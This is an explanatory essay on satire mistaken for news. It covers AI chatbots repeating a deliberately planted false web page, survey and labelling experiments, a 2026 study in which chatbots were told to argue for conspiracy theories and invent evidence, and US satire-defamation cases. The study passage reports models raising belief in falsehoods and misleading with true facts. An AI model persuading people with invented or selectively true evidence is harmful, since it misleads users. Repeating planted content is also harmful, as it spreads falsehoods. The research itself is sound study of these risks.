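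In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested this deliberately in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. He published a page on his own website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, based on an invented championship. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating it, though Claude was not fooled. The chatbots sometimes mentioned that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously.

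Chatbots don't always mistake satire for fact. Grok, the chatbot built into X, answered that no credible reports confirmed the story about Trump folding his arms, according to MEAWW's *Did Trump say he might cancel the midterms if China meddles*. This may be because journalists write constantly about Trump, so a chatbot can detect that none of them has reported the story, while almost nobody else writes about roundabout records in Cwmbran. Chatbots are probably more likely to mistake satire for fact when it is about a mayor or a small town's water supply than when it is about a president, but these single cases can't show how often they make the mistake.

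### What cheap AI writing changes

Blair didn't need AI to write 200 words, and the Macedonian sites only had to copy and paste. Careless writing doesn't seem to have stopped such stories from spreading either. Schenk (2026), in *NO Obama '$120 Million Ultimatum' Verdict For Obamacare Repayments*, found posts in which Kid Rock handed down "her verdict" and Stevie Nicks was a judge, yet a version of the same story reached the president. Several of the pages had managers in Vietnam, where fact-checkers have identified a single operation as a major source of AI-generated false stories.

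AI has made a measurable difference to how much propaganda is published. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI to write its articles. With AI, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. However, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that adding to the supply of misinformation should have little effect, because people already have more available than they want to read.

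That argument is convincing for a single story, but easy rewriting also makes copies harder to trace. Blair could find stolen articles because they used his words, and Miller found the $120 million posts by searching for an odd sentence the posts shared. An AI model could word every copy differently, which would make both methods less effective.

A user might ask an assistant for ten versions of the royalties story, each with a different senator or singer making the accusation and no sentence repeated. It is hard to see how the variations would improve the satire.

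## Who believes satirical news, and what labels change: the Ohio State studies

Blair wrote his stories to fool conservatives, so his traffic is a poor guide to how often people believe ordinary satire. Better evidence comes from Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen, communication researchers at Ohio State University, who came across the question by accident. While surveying Americans about all kinds of false political claims in 2019, they found that many of the most popular ones came from satirical sites.

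### The 2019 surveys

Every two weeks from January to June, the researchers picked ten false and ten true political stories with high engagement on social media. They reduced each story to a plain statement of its main claim, then asked people whether the statement was true and how sure they were. According to Ohio State News (2021), 1,204 adults took part. More than 800 of them answered in each round, and by the end they had judged 120 false claims.

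In Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real*, the researchers report that 23 of the false claims came from the Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site, and that at least 15% of Republicans confidently believed eight of them. One of the most widely believed was based on made-up quotes attributed to Ilhan Omar, a Democratic congresswoman. Another nine claims came from The Onion, and Democrats believed those more often than Republicans did. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

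These are the highest figures. Campus Reform's *Babylon Bee fires back at profs pushing satire ‘flagging’ system* reported that between 19% and 28% of Republicans believed the Bee's satire. But for 15 of the 23 claims, fewer than 15% of Republicans were certain the claim was true, so that range must either cover only a few claims or include people who were less than certain.

In a later paper, *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, Poulsen, Bond and Garrett counted 48 satirical claims among the 120. On average, 7% of respondents called a satirical claim "definitely true", compared with 9% for the other false claims. About 16% believed the most successful satirical claim.

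Some of that 7% probably didn't believe the claims, because people sometimes tell a survey that they believe a claim when they only like what it implies about the other party. To estimate how common this was, the researchers used another of their surveys, from the weeks after the 2020 election, which included false statements they had made up. About 4% of people said they were certain that those statements were true. If the same share answered insincerely in 2019, only about 3% of respondents sincerely believed the average satirical claim. This estimate is rough because the two surveys used different claims in different years.

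Respondents who tended to see conspiracies everywhere believed more of the false claims, but this tendency mattered less when the claim came from satire. According to the paper, satire also contains fewer conspiracy theories than other misleading news, so these respondents may have had less to respond to. The weaker effect may therefore not hold for satire that is about a conspiracy, such as a story about a cover-up in Bergen.

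People were also less likely to believe a satirical claim that helped their own party than a neutral one, although they were more likely to believe other false claims that did so. This counts somewhat against Aikin's explanation that people fall for parodies of their opponents because they already expect the worst of them. The researchers guess that people find jokes about the other side funnier, and so recognise them as jokes. The claim about Omar was an exception: 20% of Republicans were certain it was true, compared with 7% of Democrats.

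Most worryingly, claims from stories with more likes, shares and comments on Facebook were more widely believed, and the relationship was stronger for satire. At around 50,000 interactions, people no longer doubted satirical claims more than other false ones. Poulsen and colleagues couldn't tell whether repetition makes claims more believable or believable claims attract more attention. In the second case, a satirical site that depends on advertising has a reason to make its stories believable.

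### The Babylon Bee's objection

Kyle Mann, the Babylon Bee's editor-in-chief, complained that the researchers had asked people only whether they believed "some things semi-related to our stories". In a tweet quoted in NewsBusters' *Snopes calls Babylon Bee ‘Most Shared Factually Inaccurate Content’* (2019), he pointed out that the Bee's readers also see the site's name, its tagline and usually a silly picture.

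Mann was right about the method. Respondents never saw an article, a headline or the name of a source. In the Bee's headline, Omar asked why, if Israel was so innocent, its people insisted on being Jews. The survey reduced this to the statement that Omar had called being Jewish an inherently hostile act. The headline's absurd logic is a fairly strong hint of a joke, and the statement leaves it out. Poulsen and colleagues give both versions side by side and concede that their plainer wording may have made the claims more believable.

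So the surveys measure whether people believe a claim without the article it came from. Many people encounter satire that way, for instance when a relative repeats it at dinner or a president posts a screenshot. For anyone worried about satire being copied without context, this matters more than whether the Bee's own readers get the joke. The surveys can't show how many of those readers take the Bee for news. They also can't show that satire caused any of these beliefs, since a respondent who had never heard the story about Omar might have guessed it was true because it sounded like her.

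An assistant can borrow the researchers' method by summarizing a satirical story's plot in one plain sentence before writing it, then considering whether people would believe that sentence if a stranger told them. Few people would believe that the Norwegian government inflates its fjords for the cruise season, but many would believe that it hid two years of bad water tests in Bergen, even if the rest of the article was full of jokes.

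This check would be too strict if an assistant refused everything that failed it. One of the claims in the surveys came from an Onion story about Alabama's new abortion law, in which a twelve-year-old victim of abuse doubts that she can fit motherhood into her hectic life. Stated flatly, the claim is believable, and 9% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans were certain it was true. But the story is also good satire, and somebody who believes it is mistaken about one invented interview, not about what the law does. An assistant also needs to consider what people would do if they believed a claim, as in the Bergen example, where they might stop drinking the water.

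### A satire label against other warnings

Garrett and Poulsen also tested labels for false Facebook posts in an experiment published in 2019. They compared warnings from fact-checkers, warnings from other users, and a label identifying the source as a self-described humour site. The humour label was the most effective. Ohio State News reports that people who saw it were less likely to believe or share the story, thought the source less credible, and valued the warning.

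Garrett suspected that the humour label worked because it explained why the story was false. A reader told only that a story is wrong may wonder why anybody would publish it, and "it was a joke" answers that. The label probably also helps because it comes from the site itself. A partisan can dismiss a fact-checker as biased, but it is harder to dismiss a site that admits to making the story up, although Lewin's more determined readers still did.

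Most other research finds that fact-checkers' warnings reduce belief, so this experiment is weaker evidence against them than it looks. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, for example, describes an American experiment in which fact-check labels lowered belief in false claims from state media. Tags identifying the accounts as state-affiliated made no difference, apparently because people rarely noticed them. The humour label also works only if readers see it, and Blair's readers often didn't.

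Mann disliked satire labels. He told Campus Reform that they often ruin the joke and that The Onion had managed for years without obvious ones. He also asked who would decide which sites get a label, and said he wouldn't trust Facebook or Google to do it fairly. Writers can mostly avoid that last problem by labeling their own satire. Fact-checkers can also focus on articles copied from satirical sites and presented as real. Under Lead Stories' *Satire Policy*, its fact-checkers rate these copies "False" and leave most original satire alone.

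Mann's point about the joke is stronger. Lewin's book would have been a weaker hoax with "satire" on the cover. But few users who ask an assistant for a comic story need readers to be unsure whether it is true, so a notice above the title would take very little away from the story about inflatable fjords.

### What AI labels do

An assistant's story could instead have a label stating that AI wrote it, and laws such as the EU's AI Act require such labels in some cases. Most of the newer experiments study AI labels. Readers learn from a satire label that the events are invented, but they learn from an AI label only that AI wrote the text, and AI can write an accurate report as easily as a false one.

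AI labels usually make people somewhat less likely to believe what they see. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans real social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Labels of all kinds had a small effect, reducing belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 and a "manipulated" label by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief the most, by 0.34. This fits Garrett's explanation, because the more effective labels gave readers a reason to doubt the claim.

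The evidence for text is more mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested an article on a random sample of British adults, and those who saw an AI label thought it less accurate. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes a similar effect for news headlines, even those that were true or written by people, because readers assumed that AI had produced the whole story. But The Debrief reports that in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang's experiment on science posts with 433 participants, labels made misinformation more credible and correct information less so.

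People share things for reasons other than believing them, so a label may affect belief and sharing differently. In both experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share a post. In the first experiment, labels that called the post artificial, manipulated or false reduced how willing people said they were to share it. These are survey answers, and people may act differently in practice. Still, the results suggest that "AI-generated" is a poor label for stopping a satirical story from spreading as news.

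AI labels seem to have even less effect on persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a short argument, written by GPT-4o, for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay their athletes. The researchers told some participants that an AI model had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. The arguments moved people's support for the policies by almost ten points out of 100, and the AI label changed this by about a tenth of a point compared with no label. The label also had no significant effect on sharing or on how accurate people thought the argument was.

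The result may not apply to satire, because the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the arguments. A reader who learns that AI wrote a sound argument has no obvious reason to reject it, but the label ought to matter more when the story is an invented scandal.

Experiments with fake videos suggest that recognizing a fake protects viewers less than one would hope. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) reports that a video still influenced some viewers who believed the warning that it was fake. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on another study, in which faked clips lowered support for the politicians they showed, even among viewers who suspected a fake. Video may well influence people more than a written story does, but a label that corrects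 what people believe about an event won't necessarily repair their opinion of the person in it.

Lu and Yuan (2024), in *I know it’s a deepfake*, come closest to testing AI labels on political satire. They showed 2,808 people in the United States deepfake parodies in which politicians took the opposite side on climate change, with or without an AI disclaimer beforehand. The disclaimer affected how well viewers understood the video and whether they recognised it as parody. Both were linked to how much viewers enjoyed the video, argued with it or discounted it. A label's effect on parody therefore seems to depend partly on whether it helps people get the joke, and "This is satire, and the events are invented" does that more directly than "AI made this".

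### Which labels survive copying

Participants in these experiments saw the labels where the researchers had put them. Outside an experiment, people may screenshot a story, quote a sentence from it or paste its text elsewhere, and whether the label is copied too depends on where it was placed.

| Position of the label | Screenshot | Quoted sentence | Pasted text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above the text | Survives unless someone crops it out | Lost | Survives if copied with the text |
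| Inside the text | Survives if that part is in the picture | Survives only if it is in that sentence | Survives unless someone edits it |
| In the metadata | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Metadata is the least effective kind of label. C2PA, the main metadata standard, attaches a signed record to an image or other file, naming the tool that made it and any later edits. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, point out that a screenshot removes this record, and that platforms that don't support the standard may remove it too. Text pasted into a message never had the record. A watermark hidden in the choice of words could survive pasting, but readers can't see it, so it helps them only if a platform checks for it and adds a visible label.

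A notice above the text is easy to write and doesn't spoil the joke, but it is also easy to lose, and some people will skip it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) looked at disclaimers warning that AI-generated information might be wrong. The average influence rating for this information was 3.11 with a disclaimer in a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. Some participants took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty and trusted the information more.

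The signal that the story is satire therefore has to go in the text itself, ideally in the sentence people are most likely to quote. Suppose the Bergen story opens by reporting that Norway's Ministry of Things Best Left Unsaid has hidden two years of water tests. The joke would still be there if someone screenshotted, quoted or pasted the opening, and the story would still make fun of the Norwegian government. But anyone summarizing the story would probably just say "the government", which loses the joke. Even readers who see the name may share the story, as Blair's readers did with plenty of stories that had sillier names in them.

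An assistant can easily put a plain notice at the top and a joke in the first sentence. These are more than enough for the fjords story, but they offer little protection for the Bergen story, because its claim most worth repeating is that the tap water is contaminated, and a joke about a ministry doesn't change that claim.

### Stories without a label

If readers learn to expect labels on false stories, they may start to trust stories without one. Psychologists first found this "implied truth effect" with fact-checkers' warnings. When only some false headlines had a warning, people found the other false headlines more believable, apparently because they assumed somebody had checked them. The effect persists even when researchers explain to participants how the labelling works, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

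Höltervennhoff and colleagues found something similar with AI labels in a survey of 1,354 people. As intended, labels made participants less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But participants became more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabeled human-made images, and more hesitant to believe true claims when the image had an AI label. They were using the label to judge whether a claim was true, though it only shows how the image was made.

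The satirical stories most likely to lack a label are copies that somebody is passing off as news. If assistants labelled all their satire, readers used to those labels might be slightly more inclined to believe an unlabelled copy. This effect probably requires people to see labelled and unlabelled stories side by side. In an experiment that the eye-tracking paper also describes, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues told participants that AI had written certain human-written Airbnb profiles. This lowered trust only when participants thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Few people currently see enough labelled satire from assistants to expect a label on every joke.

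Quartz reports that the implied truth effect disappeared in the original study when researchers also put "verified" labels on reliable stories. Platforms could try that, although checking so many stories is expensive, but an assistant writing one comic article can't control what else appears in a reader's feed. The assistant should still label its satire, because Garrett and Poulsen measured a benefit from doing so, and none of these experiments tested whether satire labels produce the implied truth effect.

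## Do invented plots change what people believe? A film experiment and a chatbot experiment

The Ohio State surveys show how many people believe satirical claims, but not whether satire caused those beliefs. To test that, researchers have to give an invented plot to some people and not others. Two political scientists did this with a satirical film about a fake war, and in 2026 a larger team had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories.

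### A film about a fake war

In the film *Wag the Dog*, a president's advisers stage a fake war to distract the public from a scandal. *The Implications of Fictional Media for Political Beliefs* (Mulligan and Habel, 2013) compared people who had watched the film with people who had not. Viewers were more likely to believe that the US government had fabricated a war for political gain and that it would do so in future. The film was presented as fiction, and the researchers call it "outlandish".

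These beliefs are about what governments do in general, so the result doesn't show that anyone mistook the plot for real events. The general suspicion isn't obviously wrong, either. In 1964 President Johnson won authority for war in Vietnam partly by citing a naval attack that almost certainly never happened. The film may have taught viewers something false or reminded them that governments have misled people about wars before.

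It is also unclear how long such effects last. In *Our House of Cards?*, Morris and Evans (2014) noted that nearly all research on fiction and belief had measured only short-term effects.

Other conspiracy fiction has failed to persuade people. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (Nera, Pantazi and Klein, 2018) reports two experiments with an episode of *The X-Files* in which a global elite plots to take over the United States with alien technology. In the first, 78 Belgians answered questions about conspiracies either before or after watching the episode. Those who answered afterward agreed slightly less with its claims, averaging 4.35 on a seven-point scale against 4.83, though this could well be chance. In the second, 166 British participants read a recap and watched only the last eight minutes, which made no detectable difference.

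Nera and colleagues combined the two experiments and found strong evidence against a persuasive effect. The second experiment was large enough to detect a moderate effect but could easily have missed a small one, and eight minutes of television may not have the same effect as a whole film. People who already tended to believe in conspiracies enjoyed the episode more, mainly because they found it more plausible and coherent.

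*Leave the world(view) behind* (2026) describes another film that left viewers' conspiracist beliefs unchanged, and suggests that plausibility may explain why only some fiction persuades. Oliver Stone's *JFK*, which mixes invention with a real assassination, changed its audiences' beliefs about the issues it covered. Some of what persuaded them may have come from Leonard Lewin's satire, through Mr. X's speech.

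Although *Wag the Dog* is a comedy, its plot is fairly believable without the jokes, so it is consistent with this explanation. A president could lie about a war to survive a scandal with the help of only a few loyal advisers, whereas the plot in *The X-Files* requires aliens. Still, researchers proposed plausibility as an explanation after seeing the results, and there are few results to check it against. *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment*, a meta-analysis of dozens of experiments, lists only the two *X-Files* studies under conspiracy beliefs.

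### False facts and forgotten sources

People can also pick up specific false facts from fiction. *More than true or false* (2026) describes an experiment by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, who asked people simple questions, such as which ocean is the largest. Two weeks later the same people read stories containing plausible errors about those facts and answered the questions again. Some repeated the stories' errors, even on questions they had answered correctly the first time.

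One explanation is that people tend to believe what they read unless they make an effort to reject it, and a reader absorbed in a story has little reason to make that effort. Telling readers that a story is fiction may not change how they read it. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) told 1,742 people that a short story was based on either true or fictional events, and found no difference in their reading behaviour. But people can read two stories the same way without believing them equally. *Memory of Fictional Information* treats separating fact from fiction as a basic human ability, which children begin to practise through pretend play at about twelve months.

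That ability may weaken as people forget where they learned something. During the Second World War, researchers led by Carl Hovland compared the opinions of American soldiers who had seen an army film with those of soldiers who hadn't. The difference was larger after nine weeks than after five days, which Hovland called a sleeper effect. Later experiments failed to find it almost as often as they found it, according to Morris and Evans, but two meta-analyses concluded that it occurs under certain conditions. The message must be persuasive in itself, and people must have a reason to discount it that is strong enough to suppress its effect at first. They must then forget that reason before they forget the message.

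Two experiments suggest that fiction can have a sleeper effect, meaning that its influence on beliefs grows over time. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found that reading a story containing false information shifted people's beliefs, and that the shift was larger two weeks later. Jakob Jensen and colleagues found a similar delay with false information in a television drama. They concluded that fiction "can produce a delayed message effect" (quoted in Price, 2011, *Misinformation in TV Drama Can Gain Credibility*), but wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to be sure of it.

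A satire notice gives readers a reason to discount a story, but a reader could heed it today, forget it, and half-believe the story next month. This is less of a risk when the claim is absurd in itself, since anyone who remembers that Norway inflates its fjords will remember that it was a joke. But someone who only remembers something about the water in Bergen may have forgotten both the notice and the disloyal fish that showed the story was a joke.

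### Chatbots that argue for conspiracies

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four studies with a total of 3,996 Americans. The first version, from January, was titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each one to a chatbot that would argue either for the theory or against it. The conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes. In three of the studies, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue like a confident expert and allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories false.

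Chatbots don't always follow such instructions, so the researchers used software to judge from the first substantive reply whether a chatbot had tried to argue for its assigned side. The main results include conversations in which the chatbot hadn't. The table leaves out GPT-5.2, a model from the fourth study that behaved very differently.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | Change in belief when told to argue for it | Change in belief when told to argue against it |
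| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 85% | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | −18.5 |

OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference to GPT-4o, but a single instruction to be accurate cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds. This was partly because the chatbot sometimes began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the conspiracy theory. The instruction left its arguments against conspiracies about as effective as before.

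Although the researchers had given GPT-5.2 permission to lie, it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%, so a researcher who counted only refusals would have concluded that it complied with about five in six requests. Among people assigned to hear its case for a conspiracy, belief in that conspiracy fell by an average of 14 points.

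In the first study, large shifts in belief were more common toward the truth, a difference the averages don't show. Arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. Promoting a conspiracy theory seems mostly to have persuaded people that it might be true.

The chatbots didn't need many false claims to do that. The automated fact-check rated 89% of Gemini's claims for the conspiracies false, compared with 41% of Claude's, yet Claude raised belief more. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations with the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.5 points on average. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to mislead.

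A satirist can do the same by accident. Bergen's water supply really did cause an outbreak of the parasite giardia in 2004. If the tap-water story mentioned the outbreak, readers who checked that detail would find it true and might trust the rest.

### Sharing and correction

In the fourth study, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before the conversation and another after it, and rated how likely they would be to share each one. Five AI models rated which side each post took. After a chatbot had argued against the theory, the proportion of people who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After a chatbot had argued for the theory, the proportion rose by about 9 points with Claude or Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

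So people whose private belief had risen were not much more willing to say so in public. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they share because spreading a falsehood can hurt their reputation. This is encouraging, but writing a post under one's own name takes more commitment than reposting someone else's. Christopher Blair's readers only had to press a button to share a story that was already written.

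Correction worked well. After hearing the case for a conspiracy, participants read a notice that the chatbot might have used false information. A second chatbot, given the whole transcript, then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study this lowered belief by 19 points, leaving people about 6 points less convinced than at the start. One participant in the second study began 49% confident that the government was using chemtrails to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

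The researchers measured these changes straight away, so the results don't show how long the correction lasted. *Debriefing works* gives some reason to hope that corrections last. Its researchers showed people fabricated news stories and then explained that the stories were false. When they contacted the participants again later, the stories' average truth rating had fallen from about 29 to 21.

A copied satire would be hard to correct this way. The second chatbot could respond to exactly what each participant had read, and participants gave it their attention for several minutes. The writer of the Bergen story wouldn't know who had seen a screenshot of it, and most of those people would never see a correction.

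### From persuasion to satire

The increases of 12 to 23 points are a poor estimate of how much satire changes beliefs, because a chatbot told to persuade someone has several advantages over a comic story. It can answer the person's own doubts, and it sounds sincere. It can also draw on years of published arguments, since the participants chose theories they had already heard of. Most readers of a new satirical story will see it once, can't question it, and have never wondered whether its target, such as Norway, was hiding anything.

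Participants in the chatbot experiment changed their minds even though they knew they were talking to an AI and the consent form had told them that the information might be inaccurate. A general warning like this is clearly weaker than a notice that a particular story is invented, but it is close to the warning many chatbots already display.

The main difference is that the film's viewers knew they were watching fiction. Somebody who reads a pasted paragraph about Bergen may not know it is fiction, and may believe it for the same reasons they would believe any news report. In *False memories of fabricated political events*, Frenda, Knowles and colleagues (2013) asked more than 5,000 people whether they remembered certain political events, some of which the researchers had invented. About half showed some memory distortion. The invented events didn't come from satire, but participants had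 no sign that the events were fictional, so this study is closer to the case of a copied text than *Wag the Dog* is.

The film encouraged general suspicion, which is also less worrying than belief in a specific false claim. Political satire is roughly meant to have that effect, so an assistant should not decline to write the fjord story because it might leave readers a little more suspicious of ministries.

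The instruction that restrained GPT-4o wouldn't help here, because a satirical conspiracy story can hardly contain only accurate claims. An assistant can instead watch for the point at which a user stops asking for a story and starts asking for persuasion. If the user returns with comments from sceptical readers and wants replies that will convince them the Bergen tests were real, the assistant should decline, even if it was willing to write the story, because it would be doing what the chatbots did in the experiment.

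Neither experiment tested whether people believe the plot of a written satire, whether a notice or a joke prevents this belief, or whether anyone acts on it. A better test would give some people the whole Bergen story, others only a paragraph copied from it, and a third group nothing. Two weeks later, the researchers would ask all of them whether the city's water was safe to drink. The researchers would probably have to replace Bergen with an invented city to avoid spreading the rumour.

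## When satire counts as defamation: Hustler v. Falwell and Farah v. Esquire

The chatbot experiment and the Ohio State surveys measured what actual people believed. When someone complains that a satire is defamatory, meaning that it unlawfully damages a reputation, American judges instead ask whether a reasonable reader could have taken it as fact. A satirist can therefore win even if many people were fooled.

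### From levitating men to Jerry Falwell

The exact rules for defamation vary by state, but *You Can't Be Serious*, by Erickson and Bunker, quotes a standard summary. The speaker must have made a false and defamatory statement about the plaintiff, communicated it to at least one other person (called "publication"), and been at least negligent. The plaintiff must also show harm, unless the accusation is of a kind that needs no proof of harm. A statement is defamatory if it tends to injure people in their work or lower their standing in the community.

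The first of these elements is hard to apply to satire. A story in which the finance minister eats taxpayers' hamsters is false and would harm the minister's reputation in the community if anyone believed it, but the writer doesn't intend anyone to believe it.

The US Supreme Court first dealt with this problem in cases about insults. In 1970 it considered a newspaper's reports of public meetings where people had called a property developer's negotiating position "blackmail". The Court held that even the most careless reader would have recognised the word as an exaggeration, not an accusation of crime.

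A federal appeals court extended this reasoning to fiction in *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982). *Penthouse* had published a story about a Miss Wyoming whose sexual skills made men levitate. Kimerli Pring, the real Miss Wyoming of that year, sued and won a jury verdict, but the appeals court threw it out. It held that the test was whether the passages in context could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts about the plaintiff", regardless of what the magazine called the story. These passages failed that test because levitation is impossible. Courts now use versions of this reasonable-reader test in most American cases about satire.

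The best-known of these cases began in November 1983, when the pornographic magazine *Hustler* parodied a series of Campari advertisements in which celebrities recalled their "first time" drinking the liqueur. In the parody, the evangelical preacher Jerry Falwell recalls a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. A line at the bottom of the page labelled it an ad parody "not to be taken seriously". Falwell sued for libel (written defamation) and deliberate infliction of emotional distress. The jury applied the *Pring* test and rejected the libel claim, but awarded him damages for his distress.

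In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court took those damages away. It held that a public figure can't recover for distress over such a publication without proving that it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice, which means knowing the statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The Court also refused to use outrageousness to distinguish the parody from political cartoons, since jurors would judge outrageousness by their own tastes. An assistant that declined whatever it found outrageous would likewise be relying on its own tastes. It would also decline some of the safest requests, because outrageousness is largely what made the Falwell parody impossible to believe.

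The jury had already rejected Falwell's libel claim, so the Supreme Court didn't have to decide when satire is libellous. Two years later, in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal*, it confirmed that the Constitution protects statements that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts about a person. In that case, a wrestling coach had sued over a newspaper column, not a satire, that implied he lied under oath. The Court held that expressing an opinion did not by itself protect the column, because a reasonable reader could still have taken it as an accusation of perjury.

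A writer can't make an accusation lawful just by calling it opinion, fiction or humour. If a label were enough, anyone could lawfully print a believable report that a named doctor sells patients' kidneys by putting "satire" at the top. But a story about levitation doesn't need a label, because its content shows that it isn't factual.

### Farah v. Esquire

On May 17, 2011, WND Books published *Where's the Birth Certificate?*, in which Jerome Corsi argued that Barack Obama was not eligible to be president. Three weeks earlier, Obama had released his full birth certificate, which showed that he was born in Hawaii.

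The next morning at 10:50, the journalist Mark Warren posted a story on *Esquire*'s Politics Blog headlined "BREAKING: Jerome Corsi's Birther Book Pulled from Shelves!" According to the story, Joseph Farah, the publisher, was going to pulp all 200,000 copies and refund the buyers. In an invented interview, Farah admitted that the book contained factual errors. An unnamed source at the company described, with a lot of swearing, how angry Farah had been with Corsi.

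According to the complaint Farah and Corsi later filed, news organisations contacted Farah for comment, customers asked for refunds, and some bookshops took the book off their shelves. About ninety minutes after the first post, *Esquire* added an update "for those who didn't figure it out yet", explaining that the story was satire and accusing the two men of lying to a gullible audience to sell books. Farah and Corsi alleged that *Esquire* added the update only after Farah announced he was exploring legal action. They asked for more than $100 million.

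The plaintiffs lost. In *Farah v. Esquire Magazine*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a reasonable reader could not have taken *Esquire*'s post for real news. Judge Rogers (2013), who wrote the opinion, first considered the magazine's intended audience. Readers of a politics blog would have known about the dispute over Obama's birth and that *Esquire* published satire, such as "Sex Tips from Donald Rumsfeld".

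Those readers would have found the plot hard to believe. After Obama released the certificate, Farah had gone on television and published more than 40 articles on his website promoting the book. He was very unlikely to destroy it a day after it came out over a document that had been public for three weeks.

Rogers also listed smaller clues. Warren had credited Corsi with an obviously fictitious book called *Capricorn One: NASA, JFK, and the Great "Moon Landing" Cover-Up*. Real news stories seldom quote sources swearing so freely. The headline mimicked those on Farah's website, and a flashing siren appeared above the picture of the book, like the one the Drudge Report, a conservative news site, uses for sensational stories. Rogers thought the clues together left no doubt, even if no single one was enough. Farah had called the post a "poorly executed parody" the day it appeared.

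Farah and Corsi argued that the inquiries they received proved the story had misled people. Rogers replied that some readers always miss the joke at first. Newspapers in Britain and America, for example, printed Benjamin Franklin's satirical speech by "Polly Baker", an unmarried mother on trial, as real news. The legal question was whether a hypothetical reasonable reader could still be misled after time to reflect. The court also refused to treat *Esquire*'s update as an admission that the story was misleading. That was sensible, because publishers would be slower to clarify satire if they expected to be held liable for doing so.

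The reasoning works well for people who read the post on *Esquire*'s blog. But the most important clue, Farah's well-known commitment to the book, was not in the text. To someone who had never heard of him, it would sound plausible and even responsible for a publisher to withdraw a book that events had disproved. The joke about the moon landing isn't a reliable signal either, since some people believe NASA faked it. Warren's first paragraph, pasted into an email, would have been convincing false news.

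### The six-year-old in ankle shackles

Nine years before *Farah*, the Texas Supreme Court had protected a much sillier story. In 1999 a Texas judge, Darlene Whitten, ordered the detention of a thirteen-year-old boy who had written a Halloween story for school about shooting a teacher and two classmates. The *Dallas Observer*, an alternative weekly, responded with "Stop the madness", a mock news report in which Whitten jails a six-year-old, Cindy Bradley, for a book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. Officials put Cindy in ankle shackles because of her disciplinary record, which includes "sitting on her feet". The article has the district attorney, Bruce Isaacks, say he considered trying her as an adult, "but even in Texas there are some limits".

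Whitten and Isaacks sued the newspaper. The trial judge refused to dismiss the case, and the Texas Court of Appeals agreed that a reasonable person could read the article as fact. The court saw no obvious clues that the article was satire and noted that it had appeared under the heading "News".

The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision. In *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks*, Justice Jefferson (2004) wrote that the lower court had underestimated the reasonable reader. Such a reader reads the whole article, knows what kind of newspaper it is in, and notices clues such as a religious group called GOOF. A disclaimer would have helped, but Jefferson treated it as one signal among many. The officials complained that many people read only the first few paragraphs. Jefferson answered that a reasonable reader doesn't judge an article by a sentence or two out of context.

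"Stop the madness" would be easier to recognize as satire than the *Esquire* post if it were copied elsewhere, because its central event is absurd even to a reader who knows nothing about Texas. Judges on two lower courts still thought a reasonable reader might believe it. A satirist can't be certain in advance that a court will recognize satire, and *Esquire* and the *Observer* both had to pay lawyers to defend theirs.

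### Actual malice when the writer knows it is false

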